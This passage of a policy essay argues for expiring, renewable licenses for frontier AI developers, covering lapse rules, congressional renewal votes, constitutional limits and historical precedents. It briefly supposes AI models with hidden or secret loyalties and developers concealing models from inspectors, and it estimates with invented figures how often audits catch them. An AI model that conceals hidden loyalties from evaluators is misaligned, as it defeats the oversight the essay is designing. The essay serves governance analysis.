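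A milder statute could keep the hold-over but limit it. For most nuclear licenses, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Effect of timely renewal application* requires the holder to file at least 30 days before expiry to get the hold-over. An air-carrier rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of part*, preserves the agency's power to end an extension at any time. That power would help little against a hidden plot, because the agency would again have to act first. Excluding section 558(c) and allowing one short extension instead would be safer.

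### Rules for expiry day

Everyone affected should know the expiry date from the start. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the hydropower commission must publish a table each year of the licenses that will expire in the next five years, with each owner's name and expiry date. A public register of five to ten AI developers would be much shorter, and a hospital could check it before signing a contract with one of them.

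The developer would apply 180 days before expiry, and the regulator would decide within 90 days. If the regulator refused or missed that deadline, the developer would have to write to its business customers at once. The letter could scare customers away even if the developer later got its license. Requiring it only when renewal was in real doubt would limit the damage.

A training run in progress would stop at midnight on the last day of the license. The engineers would save the model as it stood and put it under the custody duties. They would get no extra week to finish, because every developer would claim to need one. To prevent a rush like the one in the Miami case, any model that finished training in the last 60 days would stay in storage until the regulator renewed the license.

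Existing customers could keep using existing public models for 60 days after expiry. The developer could not sign up new customers during that time, and total use could not exceed the average of the previous three months. Counting from the 90-day letter, customers would have 150 days to find another supplier.

A bridging extension would protect a developer from a slow regulator. It would last 30 days, and the regulator could grant it only once per term, when it had failed to decide a complete application. The developer could continue a training run already under way, but could not begin another above the threshold or start using a newly trained model. At the faster growth rate, models gain about 19% in time horizon over 30 days, which is tolerable if it avoids penalizing a company for a delay it didn't cause. If a second extension were allowed, both sides would come to treat the first as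 automatic.

The legislature might also fail to vote on the statute. All licenses would then end on the statute's expiry date, regardless of the dates on them, while the ban on unlicensed work and the custody duties stayed in force. The law should state that a pending application cannot extend a license past that date, so that developers could not rely on section 558(c).

There should be no automatic extension in this case, because members would wait for the later deadline. A legislature that needs another month can pass a one-sentence extension, much as the British orders move a date, though how many people can block that vote matters a great deal. The 60 days of continued service would still apply, so hospitals would not lose their AI tools while members argued.

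A dispute over an unrelated budget could halt frontier training across the country, though the stoppages of 2026 suggest that developers could survive a halt of a few weeks. Lawmakers who find this risk unacceptable should choose permanent licenses with strong powers of revocation, because a license that continues without a vote gives the legislature no more control than a permanent one.

### A two-year license from application to restoration

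The following example shows how the rules would fit together. The developer is invented, and all dates and numbers are illustrative.

| Date | What happens | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | The license begins, and the register lists its end as 30 June 2030 | All licensed work |
| 1 January 2030 | The developer applies for renewal | All licensed work |
| 1 April | The regulator refuses because 11 days of activity records for an unreleased model are missing; customers receive letters | All licensed work |
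| 1 May | The last 60 days begin | Train, but keep newly finished models in storage |
| 10 June | The developer starts a 29-day training run | As before |
| 30 June, midnight | The license lapses | Serve existing customers up to the limit; carry out custody duties |
| 3 July | The developer certifies that it has removed its unreleased models from working machines | As before |
| 20 July | It hands over the missing records, which it has recovered from a backup | As before |
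| 12 August | Evaluators have examined the model and found no hidden loyalty; the regulator issues a new license | All licensed work |
| 29 August | Public service would have ended without the new license | |

The developer begins its last training run at its own risk, hoping to settle the matter before July. The run needs 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips. At midnight on 30 June, it has been going for 21 days and is about 73% complete. The engineers save the model, resume on 12 August and finish on 19 August instead of 8 July.

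The lapse therefore sets the developer back six weeks. If it rents its training chips for $300 million a month, it pays about $415 million while they sit idle. Competitors whose horizons double every four months lengthen them by about 27% in that time. Customers keep their service throughout, although some will have moved to another supplier after reading the letter.

Under section 558(c), the application of 1 January would probably have kept the old license in force past 30 June if the developer had appealed within the agency and was still waiting for a final decision. The training run would have finished on time. The regulator could have argued that an application with missing records was not "sufficient", but the developer could have taken that question to court and kept working in the meantime. The developer would have had much less reason to look for the backup.

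If the regulator had instead received complete records and failed to decide, the developer could have had a bridging extension until 30 July. The run would have finished during the extension, but the model would have stayed in storage until the license was renewed.

The new license ends on 30 June 2032, two years after the old one, rather than in August, because a developer should not get a later deadline by handing over its records late. The licensing statute expires on 30 June 2031, so the new license will end a year early if Congress does not renew the statute.

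## Decide which legislature renews, and by what vote

The developer in the example depended on the regulator to renew its license and on Congress to renew the statute behind all licenses. The British Army depends only on legislative renewal, because Parliament renews one Act for all the forces.

Lawmakers could copy army renewal and rely only on renewing the statute. Any company that met the law's conditions could train frontier models until the law expired, and the legislature would vote every two years on whether to renew it. Voters could see how their representatives had voted. But the legislature would have no good way to deal with a single suspicious company. If one of eight developers hid a model from inspectors, Congress could stop that developer only by stopping the other seven too, and the developer's executives could bet that Congress wouldn't.

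License renewal by itself would solve that problem, because an agency can refuse one company and has staff to read its records. But under a permanent statute, Congress would consent only once. The agency would probably answer to the president, who could press it to renew the license of a developer that was helping him. To stop that, Congress would have to pass a new law over his objection.

In a two-layer scheme, the agency judges each company, and Congress judges the whole arrangement, including the agency's conduct. If the agency renewed the license of a president's ally despite missing records, members could refuse to extend the statute until they had an explanation. The drawback is that an innocent company could lose its permission in two ways instead of one. If a lender puts the chance that the agency refuses at 5% and the chance that Congress misses its date at 3%, the combined chance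 of a lapse is about 8%. The added risk seems acceptable, because few agencies would stand up to the president who appoints their leaders.

### Who can block a renewal

Under a permanent licensing statute, people who want frontier development to stop have to get a new law through Congress. A sunset clause shifts that burden to people who want it to continue, though the procedure for passing a law stays the same.

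Blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A majority of the House can vote a bill down, and House leaders can often kill it by never scheduling a vote. In the Senate, ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the majority supports by filibustering, or refusing to end debate (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). The president can also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain it.

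The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 are too small to overcome these obstacles alone. With 56 senators (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026), the party is four votes short of ending a filibuster and would need 11 Republicans to override a veto by President Trump. In the House, it has at least 259 seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026), which leaves it up to 31 votes short of an override. It would need fewer Republicans if it won any of the three races still undecided on 2 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

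Suppose a licensing statute expired on 30 June 2027. House Democrats could block its renewal, and so could 41 senators from either party. Trump could veto a renewal, but he opposes binding AI regulation and would probably want development to continue. He and the developers would therefore need Democratic votes, which might be hard to get. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, and reports that at least one newly elected Democrat has called for a pause in AI development.

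The president's veto currently protects developers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He expects overriding a veto to be very difficult unless supporters weaken the bill until it is of little use. He suggests attaching some measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defense bill.

A president who wanted the AI industry to keep running would have to sign the renewal bill, including any audit requirement Congress had added to it. Congress could therefore enact conditions that it could never pass over a veto as a separate law.

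People with worse aims would have the same leverage. Forty-one senators could demand a tax cut in return for renewal. A president who wanted developers to serve him could threaten to veto renewal unless they cooperated. The threat might not be believable, because stopping every developer at once would hurt the economy and deprive his own agencies of AI tools. But a company close to bankruptcy might give in. The British system has no equivalent of this veto threat, because no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708.

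A sunset clause also doesn't help pass the original statute, which would be an ordinary law that Trump could veto. Wiblin guesses that changing the president's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, would take another demonstration of AI's dangers at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers who want an expiring license may have to draft it now and wait for a chance to pass it.

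### What the US Constitution allows

Congress cannot cancel a license by a vote alone. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A statute let the attorney general allow a deportable foreigner to stay in the country, but either chamber of Congress could overrule him on its own. He allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to stay. The House voted to reverse that decision without a Senate vote or the president's signature.

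The Court struck down the provision. It held that Congress legislates when its action has the purpose and effect of changing the legal rights of people outside the legislature, and that legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president. The House's vote was legislation because Chadha would have stayed in the country without it.

If an AI statute let an agency renew licenses but gave the Senate 60 days to cancel any renewal, the Senate's power to cancel would be unconstitutional because it would let one chamber take away a company's legal permission. Requiring both chambers to agree would not fix this, because the president would still have no part in the decision.

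A plain sunset clause passes the same test. When the statute expires on 30 June, the companies lose their permission because both chambers and a president wrote that date into law years before. Neither chamber has to act that day. One chamber can cause the expiry by refusing to pass an extension, but each chamber is always free to refuse a bill. In a footnote, the Supreme Court listed "durational limits on authorizations" among the controls that Congress may place on agencies. Another footnote quotes James Madison's prediction that lawmakers would limit the duration of doubtful laws so that they needed renewal instead of repeal.

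Lawmakers worried about an accidental lapse might prefer an extension that takes effect unless one chamber objects, but that would bring back the one-chamber veto. Justice White, who dissented in Chadha, argued that Congress's failure to object could count as its approval. The majority replied that Congress cannot enact the executive's proposals "by mere silence".

Congress could not leave the president out of renewal either. A statute could not let licenses continue whenever both chambers passed a resolution that did not go to him, even if an earlier president had agreed to this by signing the statute. The one-chamber veto in Chadha was also part of a statute, and the majority held that no statute can amend the Constitution's procedure for making laws.

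In Chadha, the Court removed the one-chamber veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If a court did the same to a badly drafted licensing statute, the agency could go on issuing licenses without any legislative check. The statute should say that all licenses end if a court strikes down the renewal requirement.

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. If Congress renewed the statute for every developer except one, that company would probably challenge the law as a bill of attainder. Congress could answer that it was protecting the public and not punishing anyone, but speeches by its members about teaching the company a lesson would weaken that defense. Letting the whole statute expire would be much safer legally, because it would treat all developers alike.

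Justice Powell agreed with the result in Chadha, but on the narrower ground that the House had acted as a court when it decided that a particular person did not meet the legal criteria. Congressional votes on single licenses would have the same fault.

Congress therefore needs an agency to decide on individual companies, and must give it a standard to apply. Courts have rarely struck down a statute for delegating too much, but a rule that licenses be renewed "in the national interest" would barely constrain the agency. A better statute would list what a developer must show, such as complete activity records, an account of its internal use and a satisfactory outside audit. Judges could then check whether the agency had followed the law. The majority in Chadha relied on that kind of check when it explained why agency decisions don't have to go back to Congress for approval. Due process and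 free speech protections also limit how an agency may treat a license holder.

Members of Congress might want to give the renewal decision to an official of their own, since the president may be the person to guard against. The Supreme Court ruled that out in Bowsher v. Synar (1986), a case about a budget law that gave spending powers to the comptroller general, whom Congress could remove. According to the summary in Open Casebook's *Fidelity in the Middle*, Congress cannot keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the laws, except by impeachment, because that power would let it control how he carried them out. An official of Congress could still examine the licensing agency's work and report to members before each renewal vote.

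### A British order and an American resolution

The nearest equivalent in Congress to the yearly British order would be a joint resolution, which passes both chambers and goes to the president as a bill does. Fast-track rules would guarantee it a vote, limit debate and rule out amendments.

Congress has written such procedures before. The Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* describes one in the same budget law. A temporary joint committee had five days to send a joint resolution on spending cuts to both chambers, which had to vote on it under special rules that barred amendments. If the resolution passed and the president signed it, he could order the cuts.

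For AI licenses, the regulator could report to Congress by 1 April and both chambers could vote by 31 May. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, so Congress would have more than two weeks to override a veto before the statute expired on 30 June. The statute would limit Senate debate so that 41 members could not delay the vote past the deadline.

| | Ending permission under a permanent statute | Renewal by ordinary bill | Renewal by fast-track resolution |
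|---|---|---|---|
| Result if no new law passes | Development continues | Development stops | Development stops |
| House votes that can block it, if all members vote | 218 | 218 | 218 |
| Can House leaders block it by not scheduling a vote? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Senate votes that can block it | 41 | 41 | 51, or 50 if the vice president is also opposed |
| Support a president needs for a veto to stand | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |

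A fast track would make an accidental lapse less likely. Leaders could not keep the resolution from a vote, and nobody could attach a housing amendment like the one that delayed the Armed Forces Bill in 2026. In Britain, the House of Commons can pass most bills without the Lords' agreement, but only after about a year, which is too late when the five-yearly Armed Forces Act is about to expire.

One advantage of the 60-vote rule is that it makes it harder for one party to renew a license alone. A party that held the White House and both chambers could pass a fast-track resolution without opposition votes, and it might do so to protect a developer that was secretly working for its president. An ordinary bill would almost certainly need some opposition votes, because neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010. The opposition could ask for an investigation in return, although it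 might also ask for something unrelated to AI.

Congress would also lose the chance to attach new conditions if it renewed the statute by a resolution that nobody can amend. It could get some of the benefits of each method by alternating, with an extension by resolution in 2031 and a full act, open to amendment, in 2033. A full act every four years would be close to the British pattern of one every five. If members wanted new conditions sooner, they could reject the resolution and pass an ordinary bill.

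Neither procedure is entirely secure, because each chamber makes its own rules. A Senate majority could abandon the fast track or abolish the filibuster. Mesa reports that 51 senators can set a new precedent, and that Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership in December, wanted to abolish the filibuster. Schumer won, but he has not committed either way. A renewal law that relied on 41 senators being able to block renewal could lose that protection without any change to the statute.

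### What each legislature could make lapse

All of this assumes that Congress is the right legislature. Only Congress could end all four of the rights a developer uses, but other legislatures could end some of them.

| Legislature | Training | Computing power | Deployment | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | In the United States, and by American companies abroad | In the United States, and American companies' rented capacity abroad | Everywhere an American company offers its models | Throughout an American company |
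| California | Work that staff in the state direct | Data centers in the state | Customers in the state | Staff in the state |
| New York or Illinois | Very little | Data centers in the state | Customers in the state | Any local offices |
| European Union | Runs in European data centers | European data centers | The European market | European offices |
| A group of middle powers | Runs in their data centers | Their data centers | Their joint market | Any local offices |

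Members of Congress already expect federal law to govern what AI companies do internally. According to Crowell & Moring, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A statute requiring a fixed-term license for these activities would have a similar scope.

The states may act sooner. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Wiblin wants California to take large steps immediately, as a stopgap until Congress can act.

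California is the best-placed state because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. It could forbid anyone in the state to direct a large training run or use an unreleased model without a current license, even if the chips were elsewhere. An expiring license would also change the effect of a governor's veto. The veto of SB 1047 in 2024 left developers free of its rules, but a veto of a license renewal would require them to stop their work in California.

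But a company could move the work to another state. It would need to move only enough engineers to run the models, and a governor eager for investment might welcome them as Pennsylvania welcomed Biddle's bank. Courts might also strike down a state license that burdened interstate commerce too heavily. New York and Illinois could cut a company off from many customers but would have even less influence over training.

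Congress could also override a state license. No federal statute overrides state AI laws yet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but privacy advocates deny that a president can cancel those laws on his own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

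The wording of a federal override would determine which rights a state could still allow to expire. The override in the Great American AI Act draft would not affect state laws on the use or deployment of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under that draft, California could still let a developer's right to deploy a model expire, and perhaps its right to use the model internally, but not its right to train one.

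The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state might keep its license under that rule but lose the evidence it needs to decide on renewal. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let state laws stand if they are more protective.

Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who defends state power, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still opposes a three-year federal override of state laws, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A state license could apply until Congress passed a federal one to replace it.

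Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model on the EU market or have it withdrawn. This power works like revocation, because a model stays available unless the Commission acts. To make access lapse, the EU would have to give each model or developer a fixed-term permission. If renewing the underlying law took ordinary legislation, the Commission would have to propose it, and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to agree. Four states that together have more than 35% of the EU's population could then block renewal.

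If a European license lapsed, the developer would lose its European customers but could still train models in the United States and use them internally. The lapse would be a weak check on a coup planned inside the company, because the planners would keep all their tools and lose only some income.

Several countries acting together would have more influence. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, along with EU members, should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety rules. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that these rules would include testing before deployment and independent audits. If admission expired, each developer would have to return with new audit results. The group could not stop a training run in Texas, but it could also cut off data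 centers hosted by its members, which would matter more as developers built abroad.

### People affected without a vote

If Congress decides, people in other countries have no say over companies that may affect them greatly. Similarly, American colonists elected no members of Parliament, but Parliament kept renewing the Mutiny Acts while British soldiers were stationed in the colonies. The Declaration of Independence objected that the king had kept standing armies there in peacetime without the consent of the colonists' own legislatures.

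A Brazilian might depend on an American model at work, or live in a city whose power grid that model could attack. Congress might protect him by refusing to renew a dangerous developer's license, but it would be thinking mainly of Americans. It might gladly renew the license of a company whose models helped American agencies break into foreign networks.

One answer is to require the consent of several governments. The chance of a lapse would then depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each of ten governments had an independent 5% chance of refusing. If all ten had to agree, the chance of a lapse would be about 40%. If seven were enough, it would be about 0.1%. Real governments' refusals would not be independent, because they would react to the same evidence and to pressure from the same allies, but a unanimity rule would still make a lapse much more likely.

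Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would not start a large training run until several states approved it, which would make a rule requiring such approval hard to evade. They also suggest that a developer could give another state lasting private access to a model on protected chips without letting that state copy the weights. This would reduce the developer's exclusive advantage, but the other state could keep using the model after the license expired.

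Congress is unlikely to give foreign governments a veto over a leading American industry. If it did, developers would probably argue in court that Congress had delegated too much power to officials who answer to nobody in the United States.

Mutual recognition would require less of Congress. Each country would keep its own license but accept another country's audit instead of conducting its own. A developer would go through one thorough audit instead of ten, which would give it a reason to support the scheme. In return, before making its decision, the American regulator would let experts from the other countries read the evidence and question the developer.

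The agreement should also say what happens when one country refuses to renew. If a developer's American license lapsed, the other countries would end its access to their markets after the same 60 days that American customers get, so it could not continue through a foreign affiliate. If Japan refused, the developer would lose the Japanese market, and the American regulator would have to begin an early review and examine Japan's evidence, though Japan could not stop training in the United States.

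This would work only if the American regulator shared what it knew. Companies would object that foreign experts might learn their trade secrets, and a president protecting a developer could order the regulator to withhold the worst findings. The other countries could then insist on their own audit and, if the developer refused, let its access to their markets lapse.

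## Keep renewal from becoming a formality

A legislature with the power to refuse renewal may never use it. If a developer's executives are sure that Congress will extend the licensing statute every two years, the vote won't affect how they behave in between. The British Parliament, for example, treats most of its yearly army renewal orders as routine.

### What Parliament does with its yearly vote

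On 20 March 2018, a Commons committee spent 14 of its allotted 90 minutes on that year's order to continue the Armed Forces Act. Tobias Ellwood, a defense minister, described the history of the Bill of Rights and what would happen if the Act expired. Wayne David, replying for the Labour opposition, asked one question about discipline in modern forces and promised his party's full support. Another Labour member said it was not the time for long speeches. The committee approved the order without a recorded vote, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (*Draft Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2018*, 2018). David mentioned that peers had spent five hours on the 2017 order, but they had used the time to discuss defense in general.

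In the Lords in 2015, Baroness Jolly said the minister's speech sounded familiar because she had given it herself the year before, when she spoke for the government. According to Parallel Parliament, she also admitted that she had probably failed to answer Lord Rosser's questions in 2014 about what would happen if Parliament refused the order, which he was now asking again. Ministers can leave such questions unanswered for a year when nobody's vote depends on the answers.

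The government gave the 2025 order more prominence by moving the debate from a committee room to the floor of the Commons. Mark Francois, the Conservative spokesman, conceded that the order "might appear to be a mere formality" and said his party would certainly not vote against it. Westminster Brief (2025) reports that members then raised cadets, Northern Ireland veterans, new rifles and the future of the Royal Marines. A defense minister should have to answer such questions, but no member made their support for the order conditional on the answers.

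Members have good reasons for this restraint. They want the country to have an army, they cannot amend the order, and if they refused it, nobody could discipline the armed forces. Parliament acted differently when refusal carried less risk. After England made peace with France in 1697, members cut the army in England to 7,000 men. They also let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698 and did not pass another until more than three years later, when a new war was approaching.

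The five-yearly bills have brought more change than the orders, though slowly. One example is the armed forces covenant, a promise that people who serve should not be at a disadvantage in public services. Lord Craig of Radley told the Lords that he had tabled an amendment on it to the 2011 bill, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025). The 2011 Act made the ministry report on the covenant every year. The 2021 bill required councils and some other public bodies to take it into account in housing, education and health care. Military charities wanted the duty to cover central government as well, but ministers resisted. The 2026 bill, fifteen years after the first, extends it to central and devolved government, according to Westminster Brief.

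Most opposition amendments fail. RUSI's *The UK's New Armed Forces Bill* (2021) said approval of that year's bill was "not in doubt" and reported that opposition MPs had failed to change its text. Labour had tried to move trials for murder, manslaughter and rape committed in the United Kingdom to civilian courts, as a judge-led review had recommended. In 2026, an automated count by Parallel Parliament found that none of 44 amendments to the bill as introduced had succeeded. Such counts understate Parliament's influence, because ministers sometimes put an opponent's idea into their own next bill.

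A deadline can also make a bill worse. Lord Lancaster, who was the minister responsible for two earlier Armed Forces Acts, said in the same 2025 debate that his department had sometimes run out of time to include provisions it wanted. The 2026 bill has run late too. On 1 December, 13 days before the 2006 Act was due to expire, the Lords were still considering the Commons' reasons for rejecting their changes, according to the UK Parliament's page on the bill.

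The ministry that needs the renewal also drafts the renewal bill, and it has used this to loosen Parliament's control. Until 1955, the army needed a new Act every year. Since then, it has needed one only every five years, with a yearly order in between. Ellwood told the 2018 committee that the ministry's 2005 bill had left out yearly renewal, and that the ministry restored it only after two parliamentary committees objected. The current bill, the UK government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026*, would end the duty to report to Parliament on the size of the reserve forces under Votes A. An AI regulator or a president's staff would face the same temptation, so Congress should have its own lawyers draft each renewal of the licensing statute and publish a list of every oversight duty that the new text removes.

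### How often other authorities refuse

American regulators have renewed nuclear plant licenses about as reliably as Parliament has renewed the army's law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is not known to have ever refused a renewal on safety grounds. By its own count, it had issued first renewals, each for up to 20 years, for 96 reactors by early 2025, and second renewals for seven. On 2 April 2026, it announced its 100th renewed license, for the Diablo Canyon plant in California (NRC's *News Releases* (2026)). Three weeks later, it finished its fastest renewal review ever, the first under new federal timelines meant to speed up nuclear decisions (NRC (2026)).

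A regulator that never refuses a renewal may still supervise closely. The NRC spent about 5,960 hours on inspecting and assessing each operating reactor in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly the full-time work of three people. An owner that has to fix faults during the term has less reason to fear refusal at the end. Owners who expect trouble may also give up before the regulator decides. Diablo Canyon's owner withdrew its application in 2018 after agreeing to close the plant. California changed its mind about the closure in 2022 because it feared power shortages without the plant, and the owner applied again.

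The NRC has occasionally taken back part of a renewal. In 2022 it decided that its environmental review did not cover second renewals, and it moved the expiry dates of four reactors' licenses back to the end of their first renewals. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* criticized the decision because the commission had considered the issue in 2013 and seen no problem. Commissioner Wright, who dissented, called the reversal "arbitrary". The reactors kept running on their first renewals. In August 2024 the staff issued a new environmental statement that covers a second renewal, according to the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*.

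Dams have a similar record, with one famous exception. In 1997, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission refused to relicense the Edwards Dam on the Kennebec River in Maine and ordered its removal, the first time it had done so against an owner's wishes. The dam blocked the migration of salmon, sturgeon and other fish. It supplied only about a tenth of one percent of Maine's electricity, so the commission could order its removal without causing a power shortage. After a settlement, workers breached the dam in 1999.

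Congress has made it harder to refuse renewal of a broadcast license. Until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the practice, a competitor could apply for a station's frequency when the station's license came up for renewal, and the Federal Communications Commission might have to compare the two applicants. The commission must now renew a license if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and shows no pattern of abuse. It considers a rival only after it has rejected the current holder.

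European medicines show that renewal is less likely to become a formality when the company has to supply new evidence. An ordinary authorization lasts five years and usually becomes permanent after one renewal. In 2023 the European Commission proposed making most authorizations permanent from the start, arguing that regulators already monitor medicines continuously. But when a promising drug still lacks full evidence, regulators can grant a conditional authorization that lasts only a year, so the company has to keep returning with new data. In March 2025 the Commission refused to renew the conditional authorization of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. The decision still took eighteen months from the first negative scientific opinion, while families who saw no alternative campaigned to keep the drug.

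| Renewal | Term | Decisions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| British yearly orders under the 2006 Act | One year | One in most years | None |
| British five-yearly Acts since 2006 | Five years | Three (2011, 2016, 2021) | None |
| US nuclear plants | Up to 20 years | More than 100, counting second renewals | None known on safety grounds |
| US hydropower dams | Usually 30 to 50 years | Hundreds | Very few, including the Edwards Dam |
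| US broadcasters since 1996 | Up to eight years | Thousands in each cycle | Very few |
| European medicines, ordinary | Five years, then usually permanent | Usually one for each medicine | Very few |
| European medicines, conditional | One year | One a year for each medicine | A few, including Translarna |
| Section 702 of US surveillance law | Two to six years | Three long renewals by 2024 | None by 2024 |
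| Canadian anti-terror powers of 2001 | Five years | One in 2007 | One |
| East India Company charter | About 20 years | 1793, 1813, 1833 | None outright, but Parliament removed monopolies |

### Surveillance powers and the East India Company

Legislatures have come closer to refusing to renew surveillance powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners, so civil liberties groups have contested each renewal. Congress passed the section in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with short extensions when it missed a deadline.

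In April 2024, a 212–212 tie in the House defeated an amendment that would have required agents to get a warrant before searching the collected data for an American's messages. Opponents did get House leaders to cut the proposed extension from five years to two, which moved the next expiry date to April 2026. But the surveillance could continue past that date, because a court approves it a year at a time and those approvals can outlast the statute.

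Congress treated Section 215 of the Patriot Act very differently. The government had used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it knew of no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection when the section came up for renewal in 2015, and let the expanded power expire in March 2020. Members were willing to give up a power that the board had found nearly useless, but would not risk losing Section 702, which it had judged valuable.

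In February 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two anti-terrorism powers that needed renewal after five years. A law passed after the attacks of September 2001 had let police detain suspects to prevent terrorism and let judges compel witnesses to testify. The government had no majority and the police had hardly used the powers, so the opposition could refuse without much risk. Parliament restored similar powers in 2013, when the governing party had a majority.

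The best example of renewals changing a license holder is the East India Company, which had a monopoly on British trade with Asia and came to govern much of India. Parliament renewed its charter for twenty years in 1793, with only small concessions to private merchants. In 1813 it opened the India trade to competitors but let the company keep its monopolies on tea and trade with China. In 1833 it ended those monopolies and the company's commercial business, but left it to govern India for another twenty years.

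These renewals had real effects partly because merchants and manufacturers in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow wanted the trade. They petitioned Parliament and could tell members exactly what the monopoly cost. Parliamentary committees had also investigated the company for years before each deadline, so members did not depend on its own account. And Parliament could remove some of the company's rights while renewing others. It removed those that others could take over, since private traders were ready to carry Indian cotton and Chinese tea as soon as the law allowed it. It renewed the rest, including the company's government in India, for which nobody in London had an agreed replacement.

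The Indians under the company's rule had no vote on any of this. The 1833 Act compensated the shareholders well for their loss, guaranteeing them a dividend out of Indian revenues. In 1853 Parliament stopped setting an end date, but it still took over the government of India in 1858, after a large rebellion. A legislature can act without a deadline after a disaster, but a frontier AI license would need to work before one.

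### What research finds about sunset clauses

Legal scholars broadly agree that an expiry date does little by itself. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the most favorable case for temporary laws. A legislature facing a new risk knows little when it first votes, and a temporary law lets it decide again with better information. The executive usually knows more than legislators do, and the need for renewal gives it a reason to share what it knows. This argument fits frontier AI well, but it depends on legislators using the information.

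*Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), by Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, gives reasons to doubt that. In 2003 Australia gave its security agency the power to question and detain people who were not suspects. The power was due to expire after three years, but in 2006 Parliament renewed it for ten years. McGarrity and her co-authors conclude that a power with a sunset clause needs a thorough review before Parliament votes on renewing it, and that if the expiry date is too far off, members will have grown used to the power by the time they scrutinize it.

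Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that lawmakers learn most from sunset clauses and experimental laws when they decide at the start what they want to find out and how it will be evaluated. Antonios Kouroutakis, in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), values the clauses as a way for legislatures to regain some control over the executive. They can also help a government compromise with its critics. But members may accept a power they dislike on the promise of a second vote, and then find that officials have come to depend on that power.

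From 1976, about three dozen American states passed sunset laws, under which government agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Roughly a third of those states later repealed or suspended the laws, often because the reviews took too much time and money. Texas kept its system and gave a commission permanent staff to examine each agency before the vote, usually every twelve years. Texas has abolished or merged dozens of agencies, although most survive with changes. Some state agencies, such as those that license barbers, are also much easier to close than an army.

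This research concerns surveillance powers and state agencies, so it supports only cautious conclusions about AI companies. But like the record of refusals, it suggests that members need an independent account of what they are renewing, and that refusal must have consequences they can accept.

### Making a refusal possible

The statute should put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Conditional approval of medicines works roughly this way. The 1996 broadcasting rule does nearly the opposite, since a station keeps its license unless the regulator finds serious faults.

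The main objection is that no company can prove a negative, such as the absence of a secret loyalty. Suppose that one model in a hundred has one, and that an audit detects it 60% of the time but raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. A clean result would lower the chance of a secret loyalty from 1% to about 0.4%. An alarm would raise it only to about 11%, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the law should require specific evidence instead of proof of innocence, and why the regulator needs a milder response to an alarm than refusing renewal.

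After an alarm, the regulator could grant a partial or shortened renewal. For example, it could renew the license for six months but exclude internal use of the suspect model while evaluators examined it again, and customers would notice no change. Executives know that a regulator is more likely to impose a small penalty than a ruinous one. Congress could use the same method on the statute, for example by renewing the permission to serve existing public models but not the permission to train larger ones. That would apply to every developer, so it would not single out one company for punishment.

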